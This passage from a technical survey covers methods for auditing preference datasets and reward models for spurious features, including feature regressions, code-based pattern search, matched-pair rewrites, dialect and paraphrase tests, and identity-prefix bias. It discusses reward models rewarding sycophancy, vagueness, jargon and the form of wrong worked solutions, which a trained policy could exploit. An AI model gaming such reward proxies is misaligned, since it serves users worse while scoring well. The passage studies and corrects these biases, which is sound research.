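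Together, the features predict the labels with an average AUC of 0.672 across the five datasets that Movva and colleagues study most closely. AUC is the probability that the regression gives a higher chance of A winning to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model that they fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data reaches 0.766, so the features achieve about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. This share varies widely. It is 93 per cent for votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, but only 30 per cent for HH-RLHF, an older collection of labelled dialogues, where the audit misses most of what a reward model learns from the data.

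The feature descriptions are less reliable than the predictions. In the final version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that about 20 of the 32 descriptions per dataset passed the check, and that the mean correlation between descriptions and weights was 0.33. A description can therefore pass while fitting its feature only loosely. In the Reddit data, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raises the win rate by 29 points, while one described as a detailed response of several sentences with explanations lowers it by 10. The two features must differ in some way that their descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point for reading the underlying pairs.

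In one dataset, some annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer. The method never used these explanations, so they offer some independent support for its findings. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the features active in the same pair of answers. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

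### What a dataset can measure

If the two answers in every pair took the same view of a question, whether secular or traditional, the labels couldn't show which view people prefer. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs the dataset's measurable preferences, and those that also predict the label its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences depend only on the answers, so a developer can check them before paying for labels.

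The features found in a dataset depend heavily on how its answers were generated. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the resulting features mostly concern tone and whether the answer engages with a question about, say, abortion or declines it. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to express diverse values and wrote four answers to each prompt. Those answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in subject matter, such as luxury, spirituality or the environment.

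Asking for diverse values therefore created pairs whose answers differ in topic, so a reward model can learn to reward the topic itself. In that dataset, 29 of the 31 features with usable descriptions predicted the label.

### What annotators chose

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. For each dataset, the table lists one feature with a large positive effect on win rate and one with a large negative effect, in percentage points.

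| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty instead of a direct answer (−14) |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
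| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal answer (−34) |

Many of these preferences are reasonable, and the one for coherent language should stay. The last row shows that the regression doesn't fully control for length. It treats every extra word alike, but going from 10 words to 60 probably matters far more than going from 400 to 450. Some of the effect of length can therefore show up under a description such as "short, minimal answer".

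Sustainability is the clearest case of a topic that predicts the label. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainable or eco-friendly options have a win rate 34 points lower, so they win only about a third of the time. The annotators probably rejected these answers because the answers missed the point of the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer began with the claim that sustainability should be "at the forefront of fashion choices". Another asked how to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

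A reward model trained on this data could learn to lower the score of any answer that brings in an irrelevant subject, or of any answer about sustainability. Both rules fit pairs like these, and the second is easier to learn. The second rule would do no harm on questions about evening wear, but it would wrongly penalise relevant answers when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk but don't test whether a reward model trained on the data makes the mistake. A developer could guard against it by adding prompts for which sustainability is the right subject.

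An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists has the largest negative effect on whether a response is chosen, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of the annotators prefer prose. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn the majority's preference and apply it to everyone.

For refusals, Movva and colleagues also tested what a reward model learns. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer typically declines a sexual or harmful request, the other complies, and the user almost always votes for the one that complies. They trained a reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It picked the right answer 8.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. They then swapped the chosen and rejected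 labels in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again. Accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent, while results on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. The gain shows that the audit had found pairs that affect the finished model. Its size doesn't measure how much harm the original pairs did, because swapping labels teaches the opposite preference rather than just removing the correlation.

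### When datasets disagree

Developers often combine preference datasets. To test whether the same features predict the chosen answer in each, Movva and colleagues chose 12 features general enough to occur in most of the datasets, such as an informal tone. GPT-5-mini then marked which answer showed each feature more in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Several features help an answer in some datasets and hurt it in others. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favour an informal, expressive tone, while for PRISM's annotators that tone has the largest negative effect of any feature compared. A critical stance that stresses harms helps an answer on Reddit but hurts it in Community Alignment.

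Take refusals as an example of what mixing could do. On LMArena the refusing answer wins about 34.5 per cent of comparisons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where fulfilling a harmful request lowers the win rate by 34 points, the refusing answer wins about 67 per cent. If a developer trained on equal numbers of such pairs, refusals would win almost exactly half of them, and a reward model with a single weight for refusing would set it close to zero. With three LMArena pairs for every pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, refusals would win 43 per cent and the weight would be about −0.3. The developer would have settled how the model scores refusals by choosing the proportions, perhaps without noticing. (The calculation is only illustrative, because the two features have slightly different descriptions and the datasets contain different requests.)

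A large reward model could instead fit both datasets by learning which kind of prompt goes with which preference. It might raise the score of a joke when the prompt reads like a Reddit post and lower it otherwise. This could be correct, since people who post on a humour forum may well want jokes. But the model could also rely on an accident of how the data was collected, such as a difference in prompt length. Movva and colleagues think conflicting preferences may "wash out" or affect the trained model in unexpected ways, but they did not train on mixtures of datasets to find out.

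Opposite signs also don't prove that the annotators had different tastes, because the datasets also differ in what people asked and who wrote the answers. People wrote the Reddit comments, for example, and a joke that earned thousands of votes there may be funnier than one from a chatbot. To separate these explanations, the same annotators would have to judge answers from several of the datasets.

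### Surface patterns written as code

An embedding model may fail to capture exact wording, such as a stock phrase at the start of an answer. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for such surface patterns directly. They show GPT-4o batches of unlabelled examples and ask for patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether it contains more than three bullet points. The researchers run every pattern on all the examples and test whether it is associated with a label. They correct for the number of tests and keep only patterns that pass again on held-out examples.

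Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method for text classifiers and applied this first part to the six subsets of RewardBench 2. They measure the strength of each association with an odds ratio, which is the odds that an answer with the pattern has a given label divided by the same odds for an answer without the pattern.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Label | Odds ratio | Share of answers with the pattern that have this label |
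|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
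| Ties | Begins with "The", "A" or "An" | Rejected | 2.61 | 88% |

In the sixth subset, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

The odds ratios are easier to interpret alongside the shares. Among factuality answers with Markdown headings, 47 per cent are chosen, and an odds ratio of 2.83 implies that about 24 per cent of answers without headings are chosen. Answers with headings are therefore nearly twice as likely to be chosen, even though most of them are still rejected. When 82 per cent of the answers with a pattern are rejected, that share is weaker evidence than it seems, because rejected answers far outnumber chosen ones in most of this benchmark.

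The main text of *UNMASK* gives 161 as the odds ratio for apologetic refusals, but the paper's full list gives 161 for the narrower pattern in the first row and 25.5 for apologetic words alone. Without a correction, the odds ratio is infinite when every answer with a pattern is the chosen one, so 161 probably comes from a standard correction for empty cells, in which case its exact size means little.

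A refusal is also probably not a spurious feature here. The Safety subset contains requests that a model should decline, so declining is usually what makes the answer right. The apology is more likely to be spurious, since saying "sorry" doesn't make a refusal safer. Because refusals and apologies nearly always occur together, the counts can't show how much each contributes to an answer being chosen. Pairing refusals that don't apologise with answers that apologise but comply would separate the two effects.

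Ravuru and Srivastava write that the method "recovers known reward-model biases", which goes further than their evidence. They tested no reward model in this part of the work, and RewardBench 2 is a benchmark, so its patterns show what could distort a test score. For example, a reward model that favoured apologies for their own sake would look safer than it is. In the Focus subset, long answers with many bullet points are usually rejected, which is the opposite of the familiar bias towards such answers. A reward model that favours length would therefore lose accuracy there.

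Some patterns may come from only a few prompts. In the Ties subset, answers that name one of the houses in Harry Potter are chosen more often (odds ratio 3.60). Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise tied to one topic. A single prompt with many acceptable answers could produce it, because the statistical test treats every answer as independent. An auditor can avoid this problem by counting prompts instead of answers, or by checking how many different prompts a pattern comes from.

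### Counting sentence forms

Neither audit tests for syntactic templates. Code restricted to ordinary text operations can check whether an answer begins with "The", but it can't identify an adjective. Embeddings may capture sentence form only faintly, if at all, compared with the answer's meaning. Auditing syntax requires tagging each word with its part of speech first.

An auditor can run a part-of-speech tagger over every chosen and rejected answer and list the tag sequences, or templates, that occur often. They can then sort the prompts by topic and compare how often each template occurs within a topic with how often it occurs overall. Shaib and colleagues, who planted links between sentence form and subject in training data in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template spuriously predictive in a domain if it is significantly more frequent there than in the whole dataset. Their definition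 concerns instructions and does not distinguish chosen from rejected answers, so an audit of preference data must also take the pairs in which only one answer has the template and count how often that answer is the chosen one.

The following counts are invented. The template is the one behind "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive".

| | Film | Cooking | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
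| Both answers have the template | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Only the chosen answer has it | 220 | 280 | 500 |
| Only the rejected answer has it | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Share of all answers with the template | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Share of wins when only one answer has it | 55% | 78% | 66% |

The template predicts the chosen answer much better in cooking, where it is rare, than in film, where it hardly helps an answer win. But it is more than three times as common in film answers as in the data overall, so an auditor who only compared frequencies by topic would flag it as typical of film and look for the problem there instead of in cooking. A reward model with a single weight for the template would set that weight to ln(500 / 260), or about 0.65, mostly because of the cooking pairs. The film pairs alone would give a weight of ln(220 / 180), or 0.20, so the model would reward film answers for the template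 about three times as strongly as those pairs justify.

A real count would need several safeguards, including one against chance results. If the template had no effect, a split at least as uneven as the 220 to 180 in film, in either direction, would still occur about one time in 22. Among 1,000 templates that had no effect, about 45 would show such a split. The auditor should therefore correct for the number of templates tested, or recheck the templates that show an uneven split on held-out pairs.

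Differences in length can also distort the counts, because a longer answer has more room for any template. In the data that Zhang and colleagues studied, chosen answers were about 19 per cent longer on average than rejected ones, so they would contain about 19 per cent more instances of a template even if it occurred at the same rate per word in both groups. Comparing answers of similar length reduces this effect, as does including the difference in length in a regression, which Movva and colleagues do.

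If a stronger model wrote most of the chosen answers, all of its habits will predict the label, including those that readers never notice. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the count using only pairs in which one model wrote both answers. Community Alignment would suit this better than PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models. If a template still predicts the label in those pairs, differences between models can't explain it, though answers that use the template might also have better content.

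### What the counts can't settle

Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it does. Their regressions control for length, but answer quality, the most important other influence, is hard to measure. They left out mathematics and coding partly because an embedding is unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. An audit therefore can't distinguish the toy case from the textbook case, because the template predicts the chosen answer in both.

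The main analysis can also easily miss preferences that depend on the prompt, because it embeds only the answers. A list counts as the same feature in a recipe and in a condolence letter. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine prompt and answer in the 2026 version, the average AUC rose by only about 0.01, but on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. They suggest that sparse autoencoders that take the prompt into account might do better.

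The number of features is also a choice. With 32 directions, the method finds 24 distinct and well-described features in Community Alignment. With 128, it finds 72, but more of the directions are redundant. The extra features don't improve predictions, so they may matter little on average. But a sentence form that occurs in one pair in a thousand would barely change the average, and could still matter once a policy learned to produce it in every answer. *UNMASK*, by contrast, misses biases of topic or style because, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, a line of code can't express them.

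Even a complete list of predictive features would not show which ones a trained model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns that predicted the label, such as a negation in the second sentence, and used GPT-4o to rewrite examples to remove the patterns without changing the correct label. BERT's predictions shifted significantly for nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa's for six. Both models had learned from the same training examples, so an audit of those examples could not have revealed this difference. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no reliable effect on either model, though the test used only 27 rewritten examples and could have missed a moderate effect. In two datasets of film reviews, words such as "excellent"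 strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the reviewer's opinion barely changed BERT's predictions.

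## Testing trained reward models with matched pairs of answers

A tester can find out which features a trained reward model relies on by using matched pairs of answers, which differ in only one feature. This doesn't require access to the model's training data or internals. The tester usually makes a pair by rewriting an existing answer to change one feature. The tester can also show the pairs to people and compare their choices with the model's.

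### Why one rewrite is not enough

Comparing the average scores of existing answers with and without a feature would take less work than making matched pairs, but it mixes up the effects of features that occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative film reviews that also contain more typos. The correlations between length and score that Singhal and colleagues computed have the same problem.

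Rewriting the same answer avoids this problem, but testers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change more than they asked for. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to alter one feature and nothing else, it nearly always corrected typos as well. The difference in score between the two versions then includes the effect of the corrections.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. If an answer has the feature, the language model first removes it and then puts it back. The original is discarded, and the estimated effect of the feature is:

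effect = r(x, feature removed and restored) − r(x, feature removed)

For an answer without the feature, the language model first adds it and then removes it:

effect = r(x, feature added) − r(x, feature added and removed)

Both texts in each formula have now passed through the language model, so both have corrected spelling, and the corrections cancel out. Averaging over many answers gives the estimate for the reward model.

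Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. When the researchers put typos in more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

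The double-rewrite estimate is provably right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the language model is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must add to that of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model that lengthens an answer has to put something in, often new information, and one that shortens it has to take something out, so these changes don't cancel. Some features also make no sense for some texts. One answer in the data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size. After GPT-4o had made it more positive and then more negative, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

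For three widely used reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects of length and complexity than double rewriting did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple averaging. This conclusion applies to the models they tested, and newer reward models, such as those in *One Bias After Another* (2026), can penalise long answers.

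### Five features of model-written answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses double rewriting to study length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to weaken it. The two rewrites form the matched pair. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about language processing research, where readers need specific answers.

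The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. They also collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority as the human choice. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model scores the version with more of the feature higher in pair i, and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority chose that version, and 0 otherwise. For N pairs:

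skew = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Neither measures how much the scores differ. A reward model that added 0.01 points for a list and scored everything else equally would have a skew of 100 per cent for structure.

| Feature strengthened | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it | Model and majority disagreed |
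|---|---|---|---|
| Structure (lists instead of prose) | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness (many aspects, little depth) | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. The limit for length in the table was calculated from this average and the other four figures. Structure has by far the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, because people liked the lists too.

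The figures for jargon are harder to interpret. A skew of 47.5 per cent means that the reward models favoured the jargon-laden version slightly less than half the time. On average they didn't reward jargon at all, but people disliked it and the models failed to penalise it. If a model's choices had nothing to do with people's, the two would still disagree in a predictable share of pairs:

0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + (1 − 0.475) × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

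The actual figure was over 50 per cent, so on jargon the reward models matched people no better than chance.

Comparing skew alone would have missed how often the models and the people disagreed about sycophancy. Both favoured the more agreeable version at similar rates, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed in 40.6 per cent of pairs. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed in about 50 per cent.

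The human choices are themselves uncertain. The paper reports agreement among annotators on a scale that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement on the length pairs was 71.9 per cent, which implies that only about 16 per cent of the votes were unanimous. In the other length pairs, one different vote could have changed the result. Agreement was highest for vagueness, where about 57 per cent of votes were unanimous. But the researchers cast those votes themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge, and they knew what they were looking for.

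Vagueness may also be confounded with structure. In the paper's example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one lists labelled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Technological Approaches". If GPT-4o tended to add such labels when making answers vaguer and remove them when making answers more specific, double rewriting would not remove their effect, and some of the apparent preference for vagueness would be a preference for lists.

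The researchers gave the same pairs to three commercial language models acting as judges. These judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, far more often than the reward models or the people did. Language models often label preference data, so reward models later trained on those labels could learn the same bias.

### Tracing the disagreement to the training data

To look for a cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer was structured, that answer was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model with no other information would give structure a weight of ln(65.5 / 34.5), or about 0.64, and jargon a weight of ln(54.4 / 45.6), or about 0.18.

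The training labels slightly favoured jargon, the people in the study rejected it about four times out of five, and the reward models fell in between. The models may have learned the preferences behind the training labels fairly accurately, while the study's participants wanted something different. That would be a simpler explanation than a flaw in reward modelling. The difference could also lie in the answers, since jargon in the training data may have come with real expertise, which the rewriting didn't add. Having the study's participants judge some of the Skywork pairs would help to separate these explanations.

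The paper also argues that reward models exaggerate patterns in their data. On the matched pairs, averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences than of people's.

The reward models' correlation with these features was three times the size of people's but had the opposite sign, so the two differ by 0.48. On average, the models favoured features that people mildly disliked, which is a more serious problem than exaggeration. A model that tripled people's preferences would have a correlation of −0.36 and would penalise these features more heavily than people do.

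An average over five features is also a poor summary of human preferences, because people's liking for structure offsets their dislike of features such as jargon and brings the average closer to zero. Noise in the human votes also brings it closer to zero, whereas a reward model always gives the same text the same score. Some of the difference in size may therefore come from how the researchers measured human preferences.

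The training labels don't explain all five features equally well. For vagueness, length and sycophancy, the correlation with preference was about the same in the training data as among people judging the matched pairs. If the labels were about as unfavourable to vague answers as those people were, label counts alone can't explain why the reward models favoured vague answers. The models may have used vagueness as a proxy for a quality they estimated badly, as in the toy case, or they may have responded to the layout. Testing these explanations requires controlling the training data, as researchers do when they plant a format bias in it.

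### Retraining on counter-examples

The researchers also tried to correct the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. For structure and jargon, a quarter of these were ordinary conversations, added to keep the data realistic.

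Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, though the improvement varied by feature. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
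| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy, but both increases are within the margin of error. The paper attributes the increases to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

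The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. GPT-4o added the feature only to rejected answers, so a reward model trained on these pairs learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. The penalty helps with features people dislike, such as jargon, but hurts with features they like, such as lists. The fall in miscalibration also doesn't prove that the original labels caused the bias, because enough examples of the opposite preference could outweigh a bias from any source.

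Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the skew. For jargon, it fell from 47.5 to about 23 per cent, close to people's 20.9 per cent. For length, it fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, still well above people's 33.7 per cent.

### Dialect and rewording

Dialect is closer to a sentence form than any of these five features, because dialects differ in grammar. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They automatically translated 1,843 RewardBench prompts into it, along with a better and a worse answer to each. Ten rules changed mainly the grammar, and ten more changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

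The translation applied to both answers, so the better one should still have scored higher. Instead, accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by 4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. In the iPhone example, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN, but the order reversed after translation.

Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same text in the two varieties. All 17 reward models gave the translated texts lower scores, by roughly half to one standard deviation. On 2,365 pairs that started from text written or spoken by people, mostly tweets, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The large penalty on translated text may therefore be partly due to artificial wording. In an earlier evaluation, linguistics students who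 spoke the dialect had rated the naturalness of text produced by the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5. However, the pairs based on human text had no prompts, and reward models rarely see answers without prompts in training.

The results show that changing grammar and spelling can make reward models less accurate, but not that the models penalise particular sentence forms. The rules changed grammar and spelling at the same time, so the tests can't separate their effects.

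*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes were deliberately disruptive, such as adding quotation marks or typos. The most relevant one here is paraphrasing, in which a language model reworded the prompt and both answers. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", which changes both vocabulary and sentence structure.

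They trained a reward model in the ordinary way and measured how much each change lowered its accuracy. Paraphrasing lowered it by about 5 points on ordinary chat, 7 on difficult chat, 5 on reasoning and 12 on safety. The other changes lowered it more on average in every category except safety, by up to 22 points on reasoning. Paraphrasing therefore does some harm, but much less than the most harmful changes.

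One of the 28 changes exposed a spurious correlation in the benchmark itself. In the mathematics questions, every correct solution had its final result in a box, and every incorrect one had it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of a leading reward model fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. That is still well above chance, so the model also responded to the content of the solutions, but its original score overstated how well it could judge them.

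They then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = α · (r(x, answer) − r(x, paraphrase))²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. On ordinary chat, the average accuracy loss across all the changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. On reasoning it fell from 20.7 to 15.8 points, although the loss from paraphrasing rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points. Training on paraphrases thus helped more with changes the model had not seen in training than with new paraphrases. Accuracy on the unaltered benchmark fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the category.

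### One added sentence

Adding the same sentence to many answers gives a more controlled test than paraphrasing, because the rest of the answer stays exactly as it was. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", in front of an answer. They define two measures:

auto-influence = |share of pairs in which prefix 1 beats prefix 2 − 0.5|

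cross-influence = |accuracy with prefixes − accuracy without|

The auto-influence test puts each of the two prefixes in front of the same answer, so a model unaffected by the prefixes should choose each version half the time. The cross-influence test puts one prefix in front of a better answer and the other in front of a worse one, which shows whether a prefix can outweigh quality.

The clearest results come from a reward model trained on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with labels that reflected how many votes each comment had received. When two answers were identical except for a prefix on one of them, the model nearly always favoured the one with the prefix.

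| Prefix | How often it beat the same answer without a prefix |
|---|---|
| I am black. | 99.4% |
| I am a woman. | 98.8% |
| I am hispanic. | 94.7% |
| I am a man. | 93.0% |
| I am white. | 90.6% |

The identity also mattered, since "I am a woman" beat "I am a man" 90.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 79 to 61 per cent when Kumar and colleagues put "I am a woman" in front of only the worse answer.

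Kumar and colleagues interpret this as bias about gender and race. But all five prefixes in the table start with "I am", and all score higher than no prefix, which suggests that the model also rewards the sentence form. On a legal forum, comments that begin by identifying the writer ("I am a lawyer") may well have earned more votes. They didn't test a neutral sentence such as "I am a cyclist", which would have shown how much of the effect came from the form and how much from the identity.

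The bias seems to come from the preference data. Before reward training, the underlying language models differed in which prefixes they favoured. After training on Reddit data, all the models compared favoured "I am a woman" over both "I am a man" and no prefix (the researchers left out the smallest model). After training on HH-RLHF, whose answers came from language models, they favoured answers without a prefix. This is some of the best evidence that preference data can teach reward models to favour one kind of sentence. The correlation in the data remains a guess, however, because Kumar and colleagues never counted how often chosen and rejected comments began with these prefixes.

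Adding random prefixes to chosen and rejected answers in the training data greatly reduced cross-influence with little loss of accuracy. It helped less against prefixes that were not in the training data, but a reward model trained with gender prefixes still became less sensitive to racial ones, and vice versa.

### Tools that propose the features

All these tests start from a feature that researchers already suspect. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest what a reward model might be rewarding. Given two answers to the same prompt and which one scored higher, the language model describes differences that might explain the scores, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

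The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes example explanations for many pairs, and a smaller language model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each new pair.
3. Another language model adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
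5. The explainer trains on the results with DPO, using the explanations that passed as chosen and others as rejected.

In one example, the prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The reward model scored two wrong answers, giving 4.8 to one that reaches v = 24 through a worked solution and 2.4 to one that only states v = 4. The explainer generated the hypothesis that the reward model favours step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model was therefore rewarding the form of a worked solution even though the work was wrong.

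On 300 new pairs, between 38 and 48 per cent of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35 to 38 per cent. If each rewrite raised or lowered the score at random, a quarter would pass. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two tests.

The pass rates may also be too high, because He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once. In one example, the proposed feature was stating the source. The rewrite changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems", and the score rose by 1.2 points. But the plural "systems" also fits the question better, which may explain some of the rise. A language model that improves weak answers while adding a feature will make many explanations seem correct even when they are wrong. Rewriting twice, as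 in *RATE*, could reduce this error.

To look for biases, He and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the explanations that passed the tests, merged similar ones, and selected six that seemed unrelated to answer quality. They illustrated each by rewriting the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", a reply to a question about how well an updated model will perform.

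| Feature | Change to the example |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same prediction in other words |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | First repeats the earlier result that the user mentioned |
| Scope broadening | Adds that precision and recall could also be considered |
| Assertive decisiveness | "You should expect" instead of "You can expect" |
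| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80 to 90 per cent |

Several of these features are more specific than the usual examples of length, lists and tone. Assertive decisiveness can depend on a single verb, and the added confidence level has no basis in the question. They are still only candidates, because fifty pairs is a small sample and deciding that a feature is unrelated to quality meant making a judgement with the help of a language model.

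He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on targeted pairs, again made by adding the features to rejected answers. As a control, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lacked, they also trained each model on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models fall for superficial features, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent with the targeted pairs and to 76.2 per cent with the ordinary ones. More than two thirds of the gain therefore came from additional training of any kind. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for a range of biases. The same model improved from 69.0 to 74.5 per cent with the targeted pairs, but only to 70.1 per cent with the ordinary ones.

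## Comparing scores across prompts to measure the effect of topic

Matched pairs hold the prompt fixed, so they can't show whether a reward model scores one topic higher than another. Standard benchmarks have the same limitation because they compare only answers to the same prompt. Raising or lowering every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change their results. In one analysis, *RewardBench 2* (2025) converts the scores for each prompt into ranks before averaging them, because different reward models use different scales. This makes the models comparable but discards all differences in score between prompts.

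### How an offset changes what a developer keeps

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a tax question and three answers to a request for a poem, and a developer keeps the three highest-scoring answers of the six. A second reward model gives the same scores, except that it adds 1.5 points to every poem.

| Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tax answer 1 | 2.0 (kept) | 2.0 (kept) |
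| Tax answer 2 | 1.8 (kept) | 1.8 |
| Tax answer 3 | 1.6 (kept) | 1.6 |
| Poem 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 (kept) |
| Poem 2 | 0.7 | 2.2 (kept) |
| Poem 3 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

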